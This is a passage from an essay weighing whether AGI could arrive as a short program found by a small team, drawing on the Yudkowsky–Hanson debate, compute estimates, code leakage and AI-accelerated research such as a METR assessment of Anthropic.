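The usual reply is that a good learning algorithm can acquire the content by itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, played Go against itself for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, because a simple program had replaced centuries of human knowledge about the game. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task and that a general mind needs far more tools.

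Large language models support part of each view, because they need a huge amount of content but a short program can extract it from text. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but turning that idea into today's leading models also took data centers, specialized chips and carefully filtered text that no eight people could produce. Karpathy could write nanochat largely alone because thousands of researchers had already worked out and published the methods.

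The third step of the reasoning therefore requires everything besides the missing idea to be cheap enough for a small team. Byrnes thinks it is, because he expects brain-like AI to learn with much less data and computation, as children do. The estimate that an upbringing takes 10²⁴ operations makes that plausible. But the team would probably have to try many versions of its algorithm, and each full test of a general learner would take another upbringing. A hundred tests would take 10²⁶ operations, as much as a large commercial training run.

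There may also be no missing idea. Several network designs that differ from the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as it does. These results are consistent with the simple core already being public and most further gains coming from scale, but also with all these designs sharing a limitation that a different approach would avoid.

### Sudden arrival and AI researchers

Even a small, secretive team might not surprise anyone. AGI would arrive suddenly only if the program did little of interest until it was nearly complete and then learned quickly. Language models didn't develop that way, since they wrote poor text for years before they wrote well. Byrnes expects his brain-like approach to look irrelevant until shortly before it succeeds, and the history of language models doesn't rule that out. The finished program would still have to learn. If it learned a hundred times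 as fast as a person, it would get through twenty years of experience in 73 days, but only if it didn't have to wait for events in the real world.

A short program is also hard for one team to keep to itself. Ten thousand lines of code fit into a file of about 400 kilobytes, which is easy to copy or leak. Even a sudden discovery does not necessarily put one team far ahead. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis was a surprise, but two companies had it at almost the same time, and outsiders produced simpler versions within days.

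AI systems that do research could change how many people it takes to make a discovery. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, the independent AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

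Doubling the speed of a blind search would only let it find programs one bit longer. AI researchers matter if they make the search less blind by learning from failures and combining known ideas. Suppose that Byrnes is right about the 30 person-years and that AI agents can do the work as well as people. A thousand agents working at human speed would then finish in 11 days, if they could divide the work and didn't have to wait for experiments.

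It is uncertain whether they could. Fortnow argues on the blog Computational Complexity that using language models to solve P versus NP is like getting many cavemen to reach the Moon, because too many intermediate discoveries are missing. A reader named Patrick replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months or even days, and that mathematicians have eventually solved many problems that once looked hopeless. His reply is persuasive for mathematics, where a computer can check each proof. But a general learner is harder to evaluate, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

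AI assistance makes it more plausible that very few people could find a short program for AGI, but it doesn't make a small independent team the most likely to find it. A few large companies own the strongest models and the computers to run thousands of copies of them, so a small team inside one of these companies would have a great advantage over a team outside.
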